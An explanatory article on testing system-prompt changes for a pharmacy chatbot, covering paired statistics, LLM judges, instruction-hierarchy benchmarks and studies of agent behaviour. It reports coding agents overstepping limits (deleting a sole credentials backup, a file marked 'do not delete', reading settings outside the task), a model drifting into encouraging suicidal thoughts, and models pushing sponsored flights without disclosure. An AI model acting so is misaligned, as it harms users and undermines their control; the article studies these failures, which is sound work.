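A model's name isn't enough to identify it, because companies update models without renaming them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. The ratio of negative to positive behaviours was roughly ten to one in August and about one to ten in October. A team that tested its old prompt in August and its new one in October would have credited the new prompt with the improvement. Alternating the two prompts on the same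 day avoids most of this risk.

To get steadier results, some teams lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

Test results can also depend on whether the model's reasoning is turned on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan studied changes to models rather than prompts, but a prompt tested with reasoning on could also have a different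 effect in a product that turns reasoning off to save money.

Kaplan also recommends comparing a model with itself, which he calls a null test. The chain could run the old prompt twice on every case and count how many results change, which shows how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. It could also check that its grading detects a fault of known size by deleting the warnings from 25 of 500 good answers, which should lower the pass rate by about five points.

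### Write the criteria first

The team should decide what counts as a good answer before reading any, since people can easily find merits in the output of a prompt they like. Developers often write these criteria as assertions, statements that a person or program can check against an output.

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, compiled 12,623 assertions for 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly. In one prompt, the model is told to act as a financial analyst and list at most five highlights from a table, in a professional tone. The researchers count "no more than five highlights" as a good assertion because it is in the prompt and easy to check. They also accept a ban on repeating highlights, which the prompt only implies. They reject "the highlights should be specific" because it is too vague, and a requirement for correct spelling because it isn't particular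 to this task.

They also accept "a professional and business-neutral tone" because the prompt specifies it. But Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* gives "Sounds professional and accurate" as an example to avoid, because two reviewers could score the same output differently. Microsoft's standard is better for measurement. Under it, two reviewers should reach the same result, and the assertion should separate good answers from weak ones and work on answers its author hadn't seen. A team can still test tone if it gives reviewers examples of good and weak replies.

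GPT-4o used the text of each prompt to write the assertions in the PROMPTEVALS collection. Its first attempts missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so the researchers had it look for omissions and then remove poor criteria. They acknowledge that working with each prompt's developer would be better.

Assertions taken from a prompt mainly test whether the model follows the prompt. For example, the old 40-word limit would give the assertion "no more than 40 words", which the answer about ibuprofen and blood thinners passed. An assertion such as "mentions the signs of bleeding" has to come from somebody who knows about medicines.

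### Choose the cases

Microsoft advises collecting test cases from support tickets, usage logs, interviews and situations where an answer led someone to do the wrong thing. It also advises keeping test messages as messy as real ones. A pharmacy customer is more likely to type "can i take nurofen w warfarin" than a complete sentence naming the drug, the dose and the reason for taking it.

A random sample of messages will include few from people who take blood thinners. The chain can add another 100 questions from these people, as long as it reports the results separately or weights the questions to their true share of messages in the overall score.

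The regression test consists of cases that the chatbot must always get right. Microsoft recommends also testing harder cases that the chatbot can't yet handle reliably, so that the team can see progress. Whenever a complaint leads to a fix, the team can add the conversation to the regression test.

Long conversations need their own test cases, because a chatbot that gives a warning in its first reply may leave it out of its fifteenth. The simplest method is to save the first 14 exchanges of a real conversation and generate the next reply under each prompt. But the model wrote the saved replies under the old prompt, and it may imitate them even under the new one. The team could instead have another language model play the customer and hold a complete conversation under each prompt. This is closer to real use, but the two conversations soon diverge, so the team needs more of them to separate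 the prompt's effect from chance.

Finally, the team should split its cases into a development set, which it uses while revising the prompt, and a final set that nobody looks at until the wording is settled. Closely related questions should stay in the same set.

### Compare each case with itself

Suppose the chain runs both prompts on 500 cases, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria.

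| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 400 | 40 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 25 | 35 |

The old prompt passes 440 cases (88%) and the new one 425 (85%). The difference comes entirely from the 65 cases whose result changed. If *b* is the number that only the old prompt passed, *c* the number that only the new prompt passed, and *n* the total, then

difference = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

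standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

These formulas come from scoring each case +1 if only the new prompt passed it, −1 if only the old prompt did, and 0 if both passed or both failed. The difference is the average score. The standard error estimates how much that average would typically vary if the team drew a different set of cases of the same kind.

Here the difference is −15/500, or −3.0 percentage points, and the standard error is √(65 − 0.45)/500, or about 1.6 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference in about 95% of such experiments. This one runs from about −6.15 to +0.15 points, so the new prompt may be about six points worse than the old one, or no worse.

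With 2,000 cases and the same rates, *b* is 160 and *c* is 100. The difference is still −3.0 points, but the interval is now about −4.6 to −1.4, which is good evidence that the new prompt is worse. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. A team that stopped at 500 cases and reported "no significant difference" could release a prompt that fails about 3 more customers in every 100 than the old one did.

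Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever both versions answer the same questions. If the chain treated its results as coming from two unrelated sets of 500 questions, the interval would widen to about −7.2 to +1.2, because it would include the variation in how hard the questions are. (The paired formula is unreliable when only a few results change, and an exact test is better then.)

Rare failures need far more trials. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a roughly 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials, so zero failures in 300 trials still allows a failure rate near 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

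The team should also report *b* and *c* separately, because a small difference between them can hide many changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts and counted the questions that each revision fixed or broke. On one legal test of 49 questions, the final prompt fixed eight and broke nine, so the score fell by only one question although more than a third of the results had changed. Reading the broken cases can show the team what to repair, and a null test would help it judge how many results changed only by chance.

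### Repeats are not new cases

Because a model's answers vary, the team should run each case several times under each prompt, but it should not count those runs as separate cases. Suppose the team runs 500 cases four times each, and all four runs of a case always agree. If it counted every run separately, it would have 160 results that got worse and 100 that got better, and the formula would give an interval of −4.6 to −1.4. But the extra runs covered no new questions, so the correct interval is still −6.15 to +0.15. In published results, a sign of this mistake is a surprisingly narrow interval from a small set of questions.

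The team can avoid it by averaging the repeats for each case and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, answering four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, it is usually better to add new questions than more repeats.

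The same applies to any group of related results. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question in two of his tests but counted each question once when calculating uncertainty. Similarly, 20 replies from one conversation are not 20 independent cases. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make these corrections automatically.

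### Find out which line is responsible

Comparing the old and new prompts measures the combined effect of everything that changed. To test a single line, the team needs an ablation, which means running the same cases with and without that line.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes ablations on a long prompt that a language model had written. The researchers made versions that each left out one section and versions that each kept only one. They tested each version five times and found that the third section affected accuracy.

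Testing a line both by removing it and by keeping only that line is useful because instructions can overlap. Suppose the pharmacy prompt says "list danger signs" in one place and "never leave out a safety warning" in another. Removing either line may change nothing because the other has the same effect, and a team that concluded both were useless would delete the chatbot's only protection. Keeping one line at a time would show that each works alone. Thirty lines have more than a billion combinations, so a team can't test them all, but it can test pairs that seem to have the same effect.

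The result may also depend on how a line is phrased. The chain could word the instruction about danger signs in four or five ways, keeping the meaning the same, and test each version. If most versions improve the answers, the instruction itself probably helps. If only one does, the benefit may come from a particular phrase or from luck.

The more versions of a prompt a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will seem to have an effect by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 edits that do nothing and counts any 95% interval that excludes zero as a real effect. If the comparisons are independent, the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. Reporting only the best version makes a chance result look like a real improvement, and the gain typically shrinks when somebody repeats the test.

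A simple safeguard is to use stricter intervals, such as 99.75% for 20 comparisons, and to report how many versions the team tried. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which model is better hold up only if the analysis accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

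### Check the winner on unseen cases

A team that keeps revising a prompt until its test cases pass will overestimate how well the prompt works, even if the team tries only a few versions. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, using an agent that writes reports with citations. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's two system prompts, one at a time, and the researchers chose the best of seven candidates using 24 cases. On those cases, the score rose by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 cases about unseen topics, it rose by only 0.079. The new prompts did better on 287 of those cases and worse on 147.

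Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to questions used in tuning, but these don't explain why the gain was smaller on new topics, because they didn't raise the score even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gain to choosing the winner using a small number of cases and an unreliable judge. Testing on the unseen cases would have revealed the inflated gain whatever its cause.

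Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap. Across 17 revised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompts and 5.2 points on new ones. When they gave the optimiser the test questions, accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them. A person who reads the failures in the final set and adds a sentence to the prompt for each one makes the same mistake of using test questions to write the prompt.

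A small development set can also fail to show real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each passed 16 of 24 development cases, but their scores on 120 unseen cases differed by more than eight points.

A prompt that keeps growing is a warning sign. *TextReg* (2026) describes how tuned prompts tend to collect rules for particular cases and then do worse on unfamiliar kinds of input. Once a team has revised a prompt in response to the results on its final test set, it needs new cases for the next final check.

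### How far to trust the grades

The calculations so far assume that every grade is right. If people do the grading, two of them should independently mark at least some of the same answers, so that the team can see how often they disagree. Graders should also not be told which prompt produced each answer, though anyone who sees a series of 40-word answers can guess. Grading against specific assertions leaves less room for favouritism.

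LLM judges are cheaper than human graders and can grade thousands of answers, but they make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that their verdicts can depend on the wording of their instructions and the order of the answers. A team that uses a judge to compare two answers should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

A judge's count can be corrected if people have graded some of the same answers. Suppose the judge looks for answers with missing warnings. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula

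true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated share of answers that are faulty is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. As a check, if 93 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the judge flags about 75 of them and wrongly flags about 45 of the other 907, for a total of about 120, or 12%.

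The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If they came from 100 faulty and 100 acceptable answers graded by people, and the judge then graded 2,000 new answers, Lee and colleagues' method would give an interval of roughly 2% to 14%. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be only about four points either way, so in this case the team would do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, though one did on an easier benchmark.

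If the judge has the same error rates under both prompts, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but can't reverse it. With the error rates above, a true difference of four points would appear as three. Errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the prompts, which can happen, for example, if the judge marks down short answers regardless of their content.

Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a small difference in how accurately a judge grades two versions can reverse the result of a comparison. In his example, a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers under both versions, but it recognises 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one. It therefore passes 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real gain of two points looks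 like a loss of a quarter of a point. Testing more cases would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

An evaluator can correct for an LLM judge's errors by having people grade a sample of answers from each prompt and estimating the errors separately for each prompt. Using one correction for both prompts can be worse than using none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models and finds that a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse, because the judge was much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's.

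### Look behind the average

An accurate average can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests another prompt on 2,000 cases.

| Questions about | Cases | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 60 | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| Everything else | 1,940 | 1,600 (82%) | 1,680 (87%) |
| All topics | 2,000 | 1,654 (82.7%) | 1,716 (85.8%) |

The overall pass rate rises by 3.1 points, but the pass rate on questions about blood thinners falls sharply. Kaplan found a similar pattern in an early trial covering seven kinds of behaviour, where the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven had clearly shifted.

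The chain should choose which groups to check before it sees the results, based on who could be seriously hurt. If it checks 50 groups afterwards, chance alone will probably make a few of them look harmed.

### Do better scores mean better outcomes?

A revised prompt can pass more test cases without improving outcomes for users. Schultzberg argues that a team can rely on its tests alone only if past changes in test scores have predicted changes in user outcomes. It isn't enough to show that the automated judge agrees with human graders.

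Schultzberg tested whether changes in an LLM judge's ratings predicted changes in clicks, using 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. The judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the site's own experiments had recorded how many people clicked. The change in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the change in clicks. As Schultzberg points out, clarity and clicks are different, so this doesn't show that LLM judges are poor predictors in general.

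The pharmacy chain may have the same problem, since an answer can list every danger sign in words that a worried customer doesn't understand. To find out, it would need test scores for several past prompt changes and a record of what customers did after each one, such as how many phoned a pharmacist. Until it has that data, it would need a live experiment, like the one Kiro ran on its own developers, to see whether a higher-scoring prompt helps customers.

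## Whether models do what the system prompt says

When a new instruction in a system prompt makes no difference to customers, either the model didn't follow it or following it didn't help. To find out which, a team has to measure compliance, the share of answers that follow the instruction when it applies.

Measuring an instruction's effect also requires knowing how often the model does the same thing without it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot lists danger signs in 90% of its answers about combining medicines. If it listed them in 85% of answers before anyone added the line, the instruction changed only about one answer in 20.

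The best recent models follow simple instructions almost every time, even when the user asks for the opposite. Other models are much less reliable. There is less evidence about how models handle long lists of rules and long conversations, both of which are common in real products.

### How models learn to rank instructions

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train a language model to give the system prompt priority, but the model can still make mistakes. It has no programmed check like that of an operating system, which can stop a user from deleting a protected file by checking the user's permissions before it carries out the command.

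Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described training of this kind in 2024. They gave models examples of correct behaviour to imitate, then rewarded answers that people preferred. Mu and colleagues say the OpenAI team published few details of its data.

Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 system prompts from real chatbots and had a language model pick out the rules in each. The same model then wrote roughly five user messages that fitted the rules and five that conflicted with them. GPT-4o answered the messages, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate its answers. They also trained the smaller models to prefer GPT-4o's answer to one from a weaker model that ignored system prompts more often.

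This raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 47% to 67% on 239 handwritten test cases, which used system prompts kept out of the training data. A third of the cases still failed. A model trained this way has to generalise from its examples to prompts it has never seen, so it has a strong tendency to obey the system prompt but won't always do so.

Some models' input formats barely separate the system prompt from the user's message. DeepSeek R1's standard format puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without labelling it, and Gemma 3's merges it into the user's first message.

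Habits from training can also persist despite a system prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for unwanted habits in Claude models, run with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts made the habits much rarer but didn't remove them. The researchers aren't sure whether the specific instructions caused the drop or whether adding that much text to the input was enough. Testing a prompt of similar length without those instructions would help settle this.

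### When the user asks for something else

The most recent results come from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They tested 32 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. They ran each configuration five times on each of 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a single user message. In a typical conflict, the system prompt bans a word or topic and the user asks for it. Most of the requests would be harmless if the system prompt allowed them.

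On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these conflicts, compared with a 96.6% success rate when the user's request was compatible with it. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which each of several models followed the system prompt.

| Model | All rules | Topics and opinions | Format and wording | Private information | Which tools to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
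| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 68.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 96.7 | 79.9 | 95.7 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 41.3 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 71.0 |

The "all rules" column also includes rules about accuracy and about how the model may use a permitted tool. The benchmark did not cover the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

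GPT-4o failed about 14% of the time and GPT 5.4 less than 2%, so OpenAI's models have improved considerably. But even a 2% failure rate can matter at scale. If a chatbot has a million conversations a month and 1% of them involve a conflict, it would fail 200 times a month.

A model's overall score is also a poor guide to how well it will follow a particular rule. Grok 4.20 did well overall but failed almost a third of the tests on private information. A deployer whose prompt is mainly about customer records would learn more from the private-information score than from the average.

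Some rules were hard for most models. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A deployer who wants no tool calls can avoid this problem by not giving the model any tools. Models also did poorly (68.7%) when the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user asked to leave them out. A similar conflict would arise if a pharmacy customer told the chatbot to skip the warnings.

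### Why older results look so much worse

An earlier study, *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), found much worse results. It gave six models from 2024 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Each task was tested with six kinds of conflict, and each conflict was repeated with the two instructions swapped, making 1,200 cases. A program checked which instruction the model had followed.

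When the models had only one of the two instructions, they followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, average compliance with the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for a small Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The models seldom mentioned the conflict.

The tests differ too much for the rise from these figures to 84.6% to be read as a year's progress. GPT-4o, possibly in slightly different versions, averaged 40.8% on the older test and 85.7% on the newer one, and most of that gap must come from the tests.

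One likely reason is how firmly the system prompt states the rule. "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" could easily be a default that the user is free to change, whereas most rules in IH-Benchmark are clear restrictions. When Geng and colleagues added a sentence saying the model must always follow the rule, GPT-4o's compliance on the simplest tasks rose from 47% to 64%. The tests also score refusals differently. A model can often pass IH-Benchmark by declining the request, but in the older test it passed only if its answer followed the system prompt's instruction.

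So a compliance rate measured with one model, rule and way of asking may not hold when any of them changes.

### How wording changes compliance

McCauley and colleagues tested the effect of firmer wording using 99 cases that they wrote at three levels of strictness. Stating the rule plainly gave average compliance of 78.3%. Adding clauses that reinforced the rule, including one telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, raised this to 93.2%.

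At the strictest level, the prompt also told the model exactly how to refuse, and the average fell to 85.0%. To pass, a model had to obey the rule and refuse in the prescribed way, so the drop doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. The effect varied a lot by model, with DeepSeek V3.1 falling from 88.6% to 41.1% and Qwen 3 235B rising from 70.6% to 82.0%.

Compliance also depends on how the user words a request. If a system prompt forbids the word "example", a user may ask for the word directly, or indirectly by asking what "e.g." means. Average compliance was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones, but Grok 4.20 dropped from 96.3% to 86.3%. Most users don't know what the system prompt says, so their requests will usually conflict with it indirectly. A team that tests a rule only with direct requests may overestimate how well it works.

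### Does the system prompt have any special authority?

A model may follow a system prompt only because it already tends to do what the prompt says. Geng and colleagues found that all six models they tested favoured lowercase text over capitals, whichever instruction was supposed to have priority.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated the two explanations. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a data format called JSON or in plain prose, and tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one condition, the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message the other. In another, the user's message contained both. The difference shows how much authority an instruction gains from its place in the system prompt:

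authority effect = compliance when the instruction is in the system prompt − compliance when both instructions are in the user's message.

Moving an instruction into the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B more likely to follow it, by 45 percentage points, so the model did treat the system prompt as special. The increase was 19 points for a smaller Gemma 4 model, but the rate fell by 3 points for the smallest one and by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them, so a deployer who tests a small model only on cooperative users could easily miss this weakness.

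Llama seems to detect the conflict even when it fails to follow the system prompt. The researchers measured activity inside the model before it began to answer and predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the instructions alone. They also changed that activity, which raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% in a test of four conflicts. Changing the activity requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through an API can't do it.

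### Many rules at once

Models follow system prompts less reliably as the number of rules grows. Mu and colleagues tested five models on the prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game, to which they added between one and 20 rules. Each rule told the model to output certain text in a certain situation, and no user message conflicted with the rules. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number grew. The reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

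The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected had an average of 5.1 rules, counting only those that a tester could mark as pass or fail. The 25,000-word prompt for Claude Fable 5 presumably has many more, so a test that stops at 20 rules is weak evidence of how well a model follows them all.

A simple calculation shows why long lists are a problem. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt has 20 rules, and the chatbot follows each of them in 98% of its answers. If the failures are independent, the share of answers that follow every rule is

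0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So a third of the answers break at least one rule, even though each rule looks reliable when tested separately.

Failures are not independent. A confusing question may cause the chatbot to break several rules at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer answers. Rules can also conflict, as when listing the danger signs makes it harder to keep an answer short. With 20 rules at 98% each, the share of answers that follow all of them could be as low as 60%, if no answer breaks more than one rule, or as high as 98%, if every failing answer breaks all 20. The team can't work out the true figure from the separate scores, so it has to count the answers that follow every rule.

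The separate scores may also be too high if the team tested the rules one at a time, because adding the other 19 rules could lower each score.

Some rules are also harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, always included a title and always avoided commas, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and met a specific character count 62% of the time. If one of the pharmacy's 20 rules had a success rate of 73% instead of 98%, the share of answers following all of them would fall from 67% to about 50%, again assuming independence. Removing or rewriting one difficult rule could therefore help more than small improvements to several easy ones. This is also an argument for shorter prompts, like the one Anthropic now uses for Claude Code.

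### Long conversations

All three tests of conflicting instructions described above use a single user message. Real conversations are longer, and as they grow, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model processes.

Mu and colleagues tested whether models still followed their system prompts after 5, 10 or 20 unrelated translation or role-play exercises. GPT-4o passed 55% of these tests and o3-mini passed 82%. The researchers looked more closely at a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained themselves. It did worse as the number of exercises grew when they were spread over separate exchanges, but not when they were all in one long message, which suggests that the number of turns matters as well as the amount of text. These conversations were artificial, however, and few real customers would make so many unrelated requests.

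In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used more natural conversations to study a related problem: how far a model drifts from the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. They tested three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To measure drift, the researchers first wrote system prompts for 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. They recorded the activity inside each model as it answered questions, both in each role and as its usual self. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the usual assistant. This gave them a scale, which they call the Assistant Axis, on which they could place any later answer.

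The researchers then had other language models play users, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual role when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is self-aware. This happened with all three tested models, whichever language model played the user.

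The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the scale, so the drift did not simply build up with time. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models in their usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away from it. A team could therefore find no drift in a 15-turn test about opening hours, even if the model would drift when a frightened customer described her symptoms.

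The further the models drifted from their usual role, the more likely they were to give a harmful answer to the next question, though a model can drift without doing harm. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The models in the study had no system prompt during these conversations, so the results show drift from trained behaviour, not from a written instruction. Lu and colleagues also tested no frontier model, and the most capable models may stay in their role more reliably. A deployer who tests a system prompt on emotional conversations should grade every reply to find where any decline starts.

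### When everyone agrees but the model doesn't comply

A chatbot may not reliably follow an instruction even if all the customers and pharmacists the chain consulted approved it. Suppose it follows the line about danger signs in 98% of short conversations but only 70% of those with more than ten messages. If people who take several medicines tend to have longer conversations, the customers who most need the warnings will be the least likely to get them. The chain should measure compliance separately for long conversations and for the groups it identified as most at risk.

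If the new prompt gives disappointing results, it is safer to compare all the answers under both prompts, as before, and use the compliance rate to help explain the result. Judging the new prompt only by the answers that followed the instruction can mislead, because the chatbot may comply more often on easy questions, which would have had good answers anyway.

If compliance is low, the team could reword the line, remove rules that compete with it or try another model. It would be better not to depend on the model for a warning that customers can't safely go without. The pharmacy's software could add a fixed list of danger signs whenever a customer mentions a blood thinner, whatever the chatbot writes.

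## What prompts change in answers, actions and bias

Besides testing compliance, researchers have measured how instructions affect accuracy, product recommendations, descriptions of social groups, negotiated prices and agents' actions. Some experiments found changes of tens of percentage points, and others found no effect distinguishable from chance. Not all of these experiments changed the system prompt, which limits what a deployer can learn from them.

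### Actions nobody authorised

Coding agents can delete files and change settings, so a misunderstanding can do more damage than a bad answer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of a live service's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

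The researchers call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read a file they had listed as sensitive. They ran about 7,500 trials with four products and six models, and used fixed rules to find overeager actions in the records.

The main result comes from 76 pairs of scenarios. The two requests in each pair were identical, except that only one contained a block headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, removing the block raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 0% to 17.1%.

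That block was in the user's request. The researchers left each product's system prompt unchanged, so the result doesn't measure the effect of editing one. It also doesn't show how Anthropic's own model behaves, because Claude Code was running another company's model, GLM-4.6. The researchers repeated the comparison with two more models.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the block | Without it | Increase in points |
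|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 |

With GLM-4.6, the result got worse in 13 of the 76 scenarios and changed in no others. The paired formula from the pharmacy example gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 26 percentage points for the increase, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 76 scenarios probably overstate the usual effect, though. Qu and colleagues chose them by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. The rates were also unstable. Without the block, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% at first but 6.6% in a repeat with a different random seed.

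In their main set of 500 scenarios, the researchers varied the wording, the files and several other features at once. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of the scenarios that gave no limits and 11.8% of those with explicit limits, a difference of 2.6 points. This comparison is less precise than the paired one because the two groups contained different scenarios, about 170 in each. The true difference could be from about −5 to +10 points, but is unlikely to be as large as 17.

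The choice of product made more difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, 5.4% in Codex CLI, 10.4% in Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, so its low rate didn't come from doing less work. Each product has its own system prompt, tools and code, so the prompts may explain part of the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues, but they had switched off the products' built-in confirmation steps. Running the same product with another product's system prompt would show how much the prompt contributes.

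The rates may be a little high. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 the rules flagged and found no cases the rules missed. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

The researchers considered the consent block a flaw in the test's design because an agent that can read its limits doesn't have to infer them, but the same result gives deployers a reason to state those limits. Putting them in the system prompt would save users from repeating them, though the experiment didn't test whether they would work as well there. Agents also don't always follow written limits. In one run with explicit limits, OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete".

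*SNARE* (2026) extends this work by comparing scenarios that grant permission, refuse it or leave it unstated. In one run where permission was unstated, Claude Code read the database files it needed, then opened a settings file outside the task and copied the live database's address into its work. A prompt that only lists forbidden actions could easily leave out a case like this.

Deployers also need to know how serious overeager actions are, not just how often they happen. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores how far an agent exceeded its authority separately from how serious and reversible its unauthorised actions were. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it took a critical action in only slightly more runs (8.8% compared with 7.4%).

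### Sponsored flights and payday loans

A study of commercial instructions provides better evidence that a system prompt can have a large effect. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as assistants on a travel site that some airlines sponsored. The user could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour the sponsors but didn't require it.

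Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time. Without a sponsor, a model would presumably recommend the cheaper flight almost every time, so the prompt probably accounts for most of the sponsored recommendations.

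*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with each of ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. It averaged 46.9% for the open-weight models and 53.0% for the OpenAI models.

In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time in the original study. In the replication, GPT-4o did so 79% of the time and granite-4.0-micro 8% of the time. In about 72% of the cases where the open-weight models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

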